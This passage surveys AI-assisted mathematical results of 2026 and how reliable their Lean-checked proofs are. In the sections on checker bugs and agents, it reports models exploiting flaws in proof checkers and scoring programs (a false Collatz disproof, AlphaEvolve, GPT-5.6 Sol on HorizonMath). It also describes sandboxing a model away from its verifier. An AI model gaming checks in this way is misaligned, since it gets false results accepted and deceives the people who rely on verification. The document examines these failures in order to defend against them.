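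The main theorems depended on nearly all of the long proof, but there was a much shorter way to prove them. In *Pruned or Rewritten?*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) examined a version that volunteers had already tidied. Deleting every definition and lemma that the main theorems did not depend on would have removed only 2.8% of its lines. The readable edition, as the community adopted it, has less than 3% as many lines as the needed part of the tidied version, and almost none of its 26,018 definitions and lemmas match any in the longer proof.

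Lean made it safe to rewrite so much so quickly because the five statements stayed fixed and the kernel would reject any version that failed to prove them. The rewriting was a generate-and-check loop applied after the discovery. Passing the check does not guarantee that anyone understands the resulting proof. According to the file that introduces Sernau's version, "No mathematician has read it through". Takamatsu and colleagues also note that the division of work between Claude and the people is not public.

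The hard estimate has been more difficult to explain in writing than the rest of the proof. Rubinstein began a guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Its first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, has 265. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality about primes and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so a reader who wants a complete proof still has to rely on Lean for them.

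Baiying Liu's later account, which is about 700 pages long, does attempt a complete proof. It follows Sernau's arrangement but cites only the mathematical literature, not the Lean files. Codex and Claude helped draft and audit it. The text could contain errors even though the theorem is certain, because Lean's kernel cannot check prose. Liu thanks a reader for pointing out one error.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, takes the opposite approach, giving a short derivation that openly leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of people came to hear Thorne talk about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December.

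According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end on 22 November. Only ten days later, readers had a full written explanation and several partial ones, though they will need much longer to absorb them.

### Whether either could have done it alone

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof by itself. He says the work relied heavily on Lean and Mathlib, which people had spent years building, and on extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. He describes a collaboration of months, which fits Alpöge's remark that he and Claude had worked together on many things in recent months, but the timeline for this problem covers only six weeks.

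Yates gives the machine most of the credit, and expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. Alpöge says he chose the direction, which supports Marcus, but fell behind during the technical work, which supports Yates.

The disagreement is partly about what Claude would have done without Alpöge's guidance. Marcus shows that Alpöge guided Claude, but showing that Claude needed the guidance would require running it without any. The closest test was in August 2026, when Anthropic had Claude try to prove the hypothesis with much less guidance. Claude failed, but improved a related bound. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, then examined the work, and Claude and a third employee formalized it.

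The August failure is weak evidence that Alpöge made the difference in the autumn, because other things had changed as well. OpenAI had published the determinant argument that begins Alpöge's timeline, and the autumn work may have used a stronger model or far more computing time. Claude might have succeeded in October with only one prompt and a copy of OpenAI's paper, or it might have failed even after many attempts.

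On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours several readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Masullo may be able to repair them, so the draft also leaves open whether a person could have proved the hypothesis alone.

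Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. If forecasts were that far off for a person and a model together, they are a poor guide to what a model could do alone.

The proof shows that this combination can solve a problem this difficult. We can't infer from it how often such combinations succeed, because people rarely announce their failures.

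The work published since then does not count as a repeat because it uses the same strategy of theta lifts and determinants. On 29 November, Baiying Liu and the AI company AxiomMath separately used that strategy to extend the theorem to further families of zeta functions, which shows that others can build on the method once they know it.

Repeating the work fairly is also becoming harder, because future models will probably have the proof in their training data. A fair repeat would need a model trained before 20 November and without internet access. Researchers could then give it the same problem many times, with and without an expert, and with and without Lean.

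## Case reports: five other discoveries and who did what

Levent Alpöge chose the direction of the work on the Riemann hypothesis and stayed with it for six weeks. People did less, or became involved later, in most of five other discoveries from 2026, two in mathematics and three in theoretical computer science. The accounts of the two mathematical results are much more detailed and describe nearly opposite ways of working.

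### Unit distances in the plane

Given n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the grid. Because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1 and gives about 8n pairs. In larger grids, some distances occur even more often, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the exponent of n in the maximum number of pairs approaches 1 as n grows.

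In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many n, it constructed sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, for a fixed δ > 0. OpenAI (2026) says it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model was general-purpose and had no software for searching through proof strategies. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, add that it produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex to improve the exposition.

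Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi in which a and b are integers. The model replaced them with number systems of higher and higher degree, which form lattices in spaces of many dimensions. Suppose a bounded region in a space with f complex coordinates contains at most A^f lattice points, and roughly B^f pairs of these points differ by a number of size 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate projects the points onto the plane, where those pairs are still at distance 1. N points therefore give at least about N^(log B/log A) pairs. When B is larger than A, this exponent stays above 1 as f grows. The hard part is finding number systems with enough such pairs. The model took them from a theory that number theorists had developed in the 1960s.

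Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, explains why people had missed this. The natural way to extend Erdős's construction is to fix a number system and let the region grow. This gives Erdős's bound again for any system, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but considered that a frightening calculation that often fails.

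Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and they had spent as long looking for one as they later spent on the model's proof. Nobody had a reason to assemble them, since most people believed the conjecture. Tsimerman's failure is only slight evidence against her, because his attempt was brief. If she is right, people could have made this discovery without the model, which contributed by spending time on the unpopular idea that the conjecture was false. Arul Shankar notes that most of the model's recorded reasoning went into building a counterexample, not into proving the conjecture.

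Timothy Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. An expert can replace a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities, so a patient expert can do without short hints. In this case, the first hint, to look for a counterexample, would be a single bit, and Gowers guesses that the whole list of hints would be fairly short. The same measure can describe human guidance to a model, which also consists of hints.

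After the model produced the proof, OpenAI privately asked Daniel Litt, Sawin, Gowers and other mathematicians to verify it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Litt quickly concluded that it was correct, and the Lean version came later. The mathematicians also improved the argument. The model's proof had to control how many different primes factorize in the new number systems, but Sawin saw that one prime was enough. The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) refines the argument further and raises the exponent to 1.014. A 1984 theorem shows that the exponent cannot exceed 4/3.

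Days after the announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos could also disprove the conjecture. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, several copies of Claude Code worked on the problem separately, then one copy summarized their ideas and passed the summary to further copies. Litt called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's, although Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution too.

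A one-page disproof by Alpöge refutes Erdős's unit distance conjecture in the form he stated in 1946. For every constant C, it gives sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances. This is weaker than a disproof with a fixed gain in the exponent, because the gain here shrinks to zero as n grows. Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages, lists the disproof with its formal proof.

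The Mythos result suggests that the discovery did not depend on one company's model or way of running it. It is weaker evidence that Mythos would have made the discovery first. Anthropic seems to have tried the problem because OpenAI had just solved it, so Anthropic already knew that the conjecture was false and that a model could refute it. Even if nobody told the model this, that knowledge determined which problem Anthropic gave it time to work on.

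### A singularity in the forced Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. The official statement has four versions. A and B ask for a proof that this never happens when no outside force acts on the fluid. C and D ask for an example in which it does happen, and allow a smooth outside force. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof of C and D. Liu considers the forced problem much easier and less interesting than the unforced one.

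OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that staff heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. This prompted them to set a new internal model, much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, to work on every Millennium problem still open and a few others. They divided the agents into groups and gave statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups from C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

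The Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, were among the easier problems on the list. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that these equations can break down without outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to other groups. The successful group of about 10,000 agents received this kind of help.

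The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first one started. If 10,000 agents had run the whole time, their combined running time would have been about 100 years. They exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce the Lean proof, which is about 230,000 lines long, according to Liu.

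#### Whose ideas the agents used

The approach of using a smooth force came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built singular flows from an infinite series of layers, each well behaved, but the combined force was too rough for the Millennium problem, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem statement, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

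Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had also built on their work. Twelve hours before OpenAI's release, they announced that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Progress had been slow for most of the past year, according to Quanta Magazine. Their work was the source of the rumour, and OpenAI acknowledges that their result on the forced Euler problem came first.

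It is less clear whether OpenAI's model benefited from their work. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest it might have. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. OpenAI also says the proofs differ significantly. Either way, the rumour led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on these problems that week.

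On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force. Liu reports that its Lean library is about 600,000 lines long. Two people with AI help and a swarm under a company's direction both made major progress on the problem within months. Because they proved different theorems, their results don't show which arrangement works better.

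#### What Lean checked

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof with the Lean version and found that some intermediate steps differ. In one lemma, the written proof bounds m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from. The corresponding Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. An estimate involving the fluid's pressure also differs in both its bound and its method.

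Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct. They object that the written proof could still contain an error, because a model may repair a mistake while formalizing it. Liu describes this as a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but the objection is to the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a correct Lean proof of the same statement, with the right factors. They do not claim to have found a mistake in OpenAI's written proof.

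This affects the division of labour as well as the paper's reliability. While formalizing the existing Navier–Stokes proof for a checker, GPT-6 Astra also supplied some mathematics of its own.

#### A simpler proof

The mathematicians Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren have since simplified the written argument. They first explained OpenAI's 166-page manuscript in two papers, the second of which is *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) then gave a self-contained proof.

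The construction starts with a vortex that narrows and speeds up. This vortex alone would require a force that becomes infinite. The proof adds rapid oscillations whose average effect cancels the infinite part, leaving a smooth force. OpenAI's version corrects the remaining errors in an endless series of steps. Lei and Ren replace part of this series with a finite construction. For another part, they write all the corrections as the solution of a single equation on each range of scales. They also remove three stages from the design of the vortex.

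Their paper also shows that the force can be arbitrarily small if the fluid starts in motion. Near the singularity, the force fades faster than any power of the distance, so starting just before the breakdown and magnifying the flow leaves almost no force. This comes closer to solving the unforced problem but does not solve it, because the force never disappears completely.

### Three results in theoretical computer science

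The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Sorting the list and searching it from both ends takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network. The standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent by a fixed amount, and had used this to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster than they are now.

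Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement would save about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra work the new algorithm may need. The result's importance is theoretical, because arguments that relied on the old assumptions no longer hold. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explained that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it, which would have been very hard to do without checking how it worked.

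The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how many bits of an input a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question about it. For some specially structured inputs, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The conjecture implies that this cannot happen on most random inputs. If a quantum computer makes d reads, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2d in the input bits. The conjecture is that whenever such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can read that bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the answer is nearly settled.

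The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November 2026. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through the argument and understood it.

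The fifth result concerns minimum spanning trees. In a network whose links have numerical weights, a minimum spanning tree connects all the points with the smallest total weight. A randomized algorithm from 1995 finds one in average time proportional to the number of links. For decades nobody knew how to guarantee this speed without random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for doing so on 23 November 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three authors verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

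### Where outside help entered

| Discovery | Who chose the problem | Who found the argument | What checked it | Who improved it | Another system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | OpenAI, from a collection | Internal OpenAI model | Mathematicians, later Lean | Sawin and others | Claude Mythos, slightly weaker |
| Forced Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, after a rumour | About 10,000 agents, with staff guidance | Lean | Lei and Ren | None known; related results by Buckmaster and Alpöge |
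| 3SUM and shortest paths | Unclear | Internal Anthropic model | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | The same two | None known |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | Unclear | Physical Superintelligence's system with an Anthropic model | Lean and experts | Unclear | None known |
| Minimum spanning trees | Probably the three authors | GPT-6.2 Astra | Khanna, Putterman and Song | The same three | None known |

In four of the five cases, the people named in these accounts mostly became involved after the model had found the main argument. They checked, shortened, strengthened or explained it. In the fifth case, the forced Navier–Stokes proof, staff intervened several times during the search.

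Giving agents the Euler proof probably helped more than telling a group which version of the problem to attempt. The choice of version is a short hint in Gowers's sense, and with only four versions, agents dividing themselves evenly would still have put a quarter of their effort into each. The proof was a much longer hint, and agents without it might have needed much more time. But the model had found that proof itself, so a harness could in principle have passed it on without any human judgement. OpenAI has not reported a run that tests this.

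None of the accounts shows that a proof checker helped find the central idea. In the unit-distance and Navier–Stokes cases, Lean came after the discovery. For the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, it is unclear whether the research system used Lean during its three-day run or only at the end. Other kinds of checking could have helped. The Navier–Stokes agents could run code to test calculations, and agents in the same group could criticize one another's work.

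Four of the five results establish that something exists, whether a family of point sets, a fluid flow, or a faster algorithm. A scoring program like FunSearch's could not have certified them, because each needed a proof about the object as well as the object itself. Running an algorithm on examples does not prove how its running time grows, and checking a few point sets does not prove a claim about infinitely many n.

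Gowers was relieved in May that OpenAI's model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture and not a proof, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He also expected AI to solve problems that would be harder to explain away, and within six months it did. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns every polynomial of a certain kind, and the Riemann hypothesis concerns every zero of a function, so trying many examples could not have proved either.

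### What the successes leave out

People report these cases because the systems succeeded. Litt observes that the best autonomous results had come from running AI on whole lists of problems, some of which it solved. Wood warns that the unit distance proof does not show how often AI has produced a purported proof that was wrong. OpenAI's announcement of that proof gives neither the number of problems in the collection nor the number of failures.

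OpenAI reran its models on the unit distance problem with varying amounts of compute to measure how often they solved it. These repeated runs are better evidence than a single success because they show whether the first was a fluke. But OpenAI already knew its model could solve this problem, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the collection.

The Navier–Stokes effort gives a rough idea of how much was attempted for one success. OpenAI tried all six Millennium problems that were open at the start of September and solved one. About 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. However, the other five Millennium problems did not get a full trial, because staff moved agents away from them once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

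None of the five discoveries has a controlled comparison. For Navier–Stokes, this would require running the same model with the same computing budget but no staff guidance, then repeating the run with one agent instead of thousands. For the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, it would require running the Anthropic model without Physical Superintelligence's software. Outsiders cannot do either experiment because the models are not public.

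The minimum spanning tree case is the best candidate for an outside test because anyone can use GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing runs with and without a verifier, all without internet access, would show whether the verifier makes success more likely or less expensive. If the model can find the main ideas almost unaided, as the authors' account suggests, these runs could not show that a verifier makes an otherwise impossible discovery possible.

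## How reliable the checked results are

People who announce an AI proof often add that Lean has checked it. How much this tells a reader depends on which statement Lean checked, and how. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, set out four questions to ask in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
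2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it rest on a flaw in the checker?

Buzzard was writing partly about OpenAI's October release. He had no reason to think that its Lean code would fail any of these tests, but for many of the papers nobody had yet run all the tests.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a faulty Lean version, slightly rearranged here:

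```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers. The code compiles because it is a well-formed statement. But ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A correct version requires a, b and c to be greater than 0.

Someone would soon notice this mistake, because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone correctly required positive numbers but covered only exponents that are multiples of 4. Fermat proved that case, so Lean would accept a proof, and only a person who read the statement would notice that most exponents were missing.

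Buzzard found a milder form of this problem in OpenAI's release. For around 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary's proof impressive. If the same share of OpenAI's full solutions has this gap, the earlier rough estimate of 98 full solutions with Lean proofs falls to about 85.

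A Lean expert can usually compare two statements quickly, but some formal statements are very long. Mathlib does not yet contain all the concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, so a proposed Lean statement of it relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. A mistake in any of the definitions could change what the statement means.

The same difficulty arises with a finished proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. AxiomMath announced a Lean proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that AxiomMath's system proved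 it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. However, a definition that also admitted extra groups could leave the theorem true but weaker.

Small projects make such mistakes too. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* did a self-audit of its 26 Lean files using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved. More kernels would not have helped, because kernels do not check the pages that describe the files.

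Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, even if it could also solve the halting problem (telling whether any given program will ever stop). But their theorem is about all possible texts, so it does not rule out a person checking one short statement, such as the nine lines that state the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

### Does the code compile?

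A small proof compiles in seconds, but Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, although it is only about five times the length. Anyone may in principle check a proof of this size, but few mathematicians have a computer that can do it.

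A build may also succeed without including the main theorem, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells readers to confirm that the build includes the theorem's file. Files that compile in one version of Lean may fail in another. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest release, and its owners had to repair them.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Code can compile even if its proofs contain gaps or rely on extra axioms, so its main theorem may still be unproved. Comparator rules this out and confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on match the trusted challenge file.

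These guarantees depend on conditions listed on Reservoir's page for Comparator, including that the sandbox works and that Lean's kernel is correct. If the user also turns on nanoda, the separately written kernel, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct. Adamczewski and Bloom took a further precaution for FrontierMath Erdős by running the model and Comparator in separate containers without network access. Only the proof's source code passes from the model's container to Comparator's, so altering its own copy of Lean or Mathlib would not help the model.

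Lean's reference manual calls Comparator with external checkers the "gold standard". According to the manual, this level of protection is necessary only in high-risk situations, such as those involving unaligned AI or proof competitions with large rewards.

The list of axioms can cause false alarms. When Artificial Wasteland moved to the newest version of Lean, eight theorems appeared to depend on an additional axiom, even though nobody had changed the proofs. The new version proved a basic fact about whole numbers in a different way, using one of Lean's three standard axioms, but the theorems meant the same as before.

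### Can the checker be wrong?

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI help, that used a bug in Lean's kernel. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July. A kernel that accepts a contradiction can be made to accept any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after the report.

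According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could also let a false proof past Comparator. It was more serious than a bug fixed six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator was safe from the earlier bug, according to the notes for the release that fixed it (2026).

A week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the Collatz disproof, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. An up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, since the false proof needed a different flaw in each, but that people have to keep them up to date.

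Two kernels with independent errors should very rarely accept the same false proof, but this proof relied on flaws in both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Multiplying the kernels' error rates is a good guide to the risk from accidental errors, but it greatly understates the risk from a proposer that searches for flaws, as AlphaEvolve did when it exploited gaps in its scoring programs.

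Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof checker Isabelle, doubts that rechecking is worthwhile. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Rechecking requires the system to store a complete record of each proof, which can take a great deal of memory. Isabelle does not need this record because it follows an older design in which the programming language itself lets only the kernel create theorems. Paulson adds that Isabelle has also had bugs of this kind.

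De Moura's account, published two days later, contains some evidence for the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson had asked for a case where a checker catches an error in a proof that people already believe, and this is not quite that, because Selsam was looking for bugs deliberately. But it does show that a second kernel would have blocked many false proofs.

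#### Checkers that come with a proof

A more thorough remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Mario Carneiro had been working on this for years, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the work had already uncovered one bug in Lean. His checker still had the July bug because it copied the official kernel's handling of the definitions involved, which his proof did not yet cover. De Moura says finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

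At the end of July, Breitner tried a different approach and asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system, so that people could trust every accepted proof without trusting the checker. This checker handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He then turned to con-leche, the checker later used on the Riemann proof.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof of its consistency, under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and needs 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

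The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This apparent circularity would matter only if the official kernel had an undiscovered bug and Claude's proof depended on it. Another possible weakness is the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

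Since October, Lean has included a command that rechecks a project with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron as well as the official kernel. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena. External checkers matter because, according to Lean's notes on the kernel repairs, some of the bugs could get past Comparator unless an external checker also ran.

Size is now a bigger obstacle. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura writes that the current way of using external kernels will not work at that scale, and his team is developing methods that recheck only what has changed.

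#### Whether AI agents look for such bugs

Breitner had not seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean unprompted, only publicity stunts that made it look as if one had. But models do exploit weaker checkers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on HorizonMath. Agents may leave Lean alone mainly because its bugs are hard to find, which may change.

### Formalizing a proof after its discovery

Until recently, most published proofs were never formally checked because translating them took too long. Formalizing the Kepler proof took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. According to Hales, in March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced an AI formalization, of about the same length, for the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions. It had announced the 8-dimensional case about a week earlier.

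Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was far larger, with 13.4 million lines written in 11 days. It follows a 1995 account of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. It covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, but an earlier formalization by other researchers covers the "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37. Together, the two cover every odd prime exponent. Buzzard ran Comparator on the result, and it passed.

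Buzzard says mathematicians learn essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the formalization, since he was already 99.9% sure of the proof and most number theorists were completely sure. He is more interested in what AI can check next. Some papers in his field rely on results that are "known to the experts" but nobody has written down in full. Formalizing such a paper would mean either writing those results out or showing that they are missing.

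The guarantee covers the final theorem, but the intermediate results may differ from the published ones. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared these results with the papers they came from, using one AI agent to look for differences and another to challenge the first agent's findings. Some of the Lean results cover only Frey curves, the special elliptic curves that a solution to Fermat's equation would produce, while the original theorems are more general. Others use different definitions. Asher found no mathematical error in either version, but anyone who wants to use one of these theorems elsewhere has to read its formal statement first.

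Statements can also change while an AI is still working. An agent that cannot prove a lemma may alter it slightly, and many such repairs can turn the target into a different theorem. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, try to prevent this by dividing the work among four kinds of agent:

| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Blueprinter | Splits the written proof into lemmas and states each in Lean, leaving the proofs blank |
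| Target-Reviewer | Compares the main theorems with the statements that people supplied, and cannot edit anything |
| Worker | Proves one lemma or reports a problem with it |
| Refiner | Repairs the problems that other agents report |

The Target-Reviewer has to approve the main theorems before any Worker starts, because a wrong target would waste all the later effort. Each lemma has a description in ordinary language next to its Lean version. If the two versions list different dependencies, a program rejects the change.

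In three runs without human help, LeanMarathon formalized seven main theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. Harmonic's Aristotle, working as a single agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show that LeanMarathon succeeded because of its Target-Reviewer. The Target-Reviewer is also a language model and can approve a wrong statement.

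### What each kind of check misses

The Palomar registry, which opened in August 2026, combines a formal check with a language model's judgment. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) compares it to a preprint server for Lean proofs. An author submits a short challenge file that states the results in readable Lean, a solution of any length, and a description in ordinary language. Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly what the challenge file states, and a language model then judges whether the description matches. Tao stresses that this falls well short of peer review, because nobody assesses whether the work is new or interesting.

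Palomar's second check is meant to catch the kind of mismatch Buzzard found in OpenAI's release. It is the less dependable of the two checks because language models sometimes approve things that are wrong. The short challenge file partly makes up for this because people can check it themselves. The file helps less when the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions, as with the simple groups.

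| Check | Good at finding | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | Invalid steps and gaps | A wrong or weak statement, errors in the written proof, missing credit |
| Language model | Mismatched descriptions, many invalid steps | Subtle errors, especially those it shares with the author |
| Human expert | Weak statements, borrowed ideas, missing credit | Small slips in long proofs, and anything too long to read |

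Buzzard notes that none of the three papers OpenAI withdrew from its October release had Lean code. This is only slight evidence that the papers with Lean code are more likely to be correct, because all three were withdrawn over the same sign error. Language models can find errors in written proofs, as OSVerify did, but they may miss some.

Experts may also read a proof less carefully once they hear that Lean has checked it. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved part of a conjecture about quantum games in 2016, and OpenAI later produced a proof of the rest. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed OpenAI's proof was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", and said he would need time to digest it. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it relies on somebody having asked Buzzard's four questions.

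### The Yang–Mills committee

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the quantum version of the theory exists as a precise mathematical object and that its particles have a minimum mass above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI gave a proof of existence, which is half of the problem, to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross.

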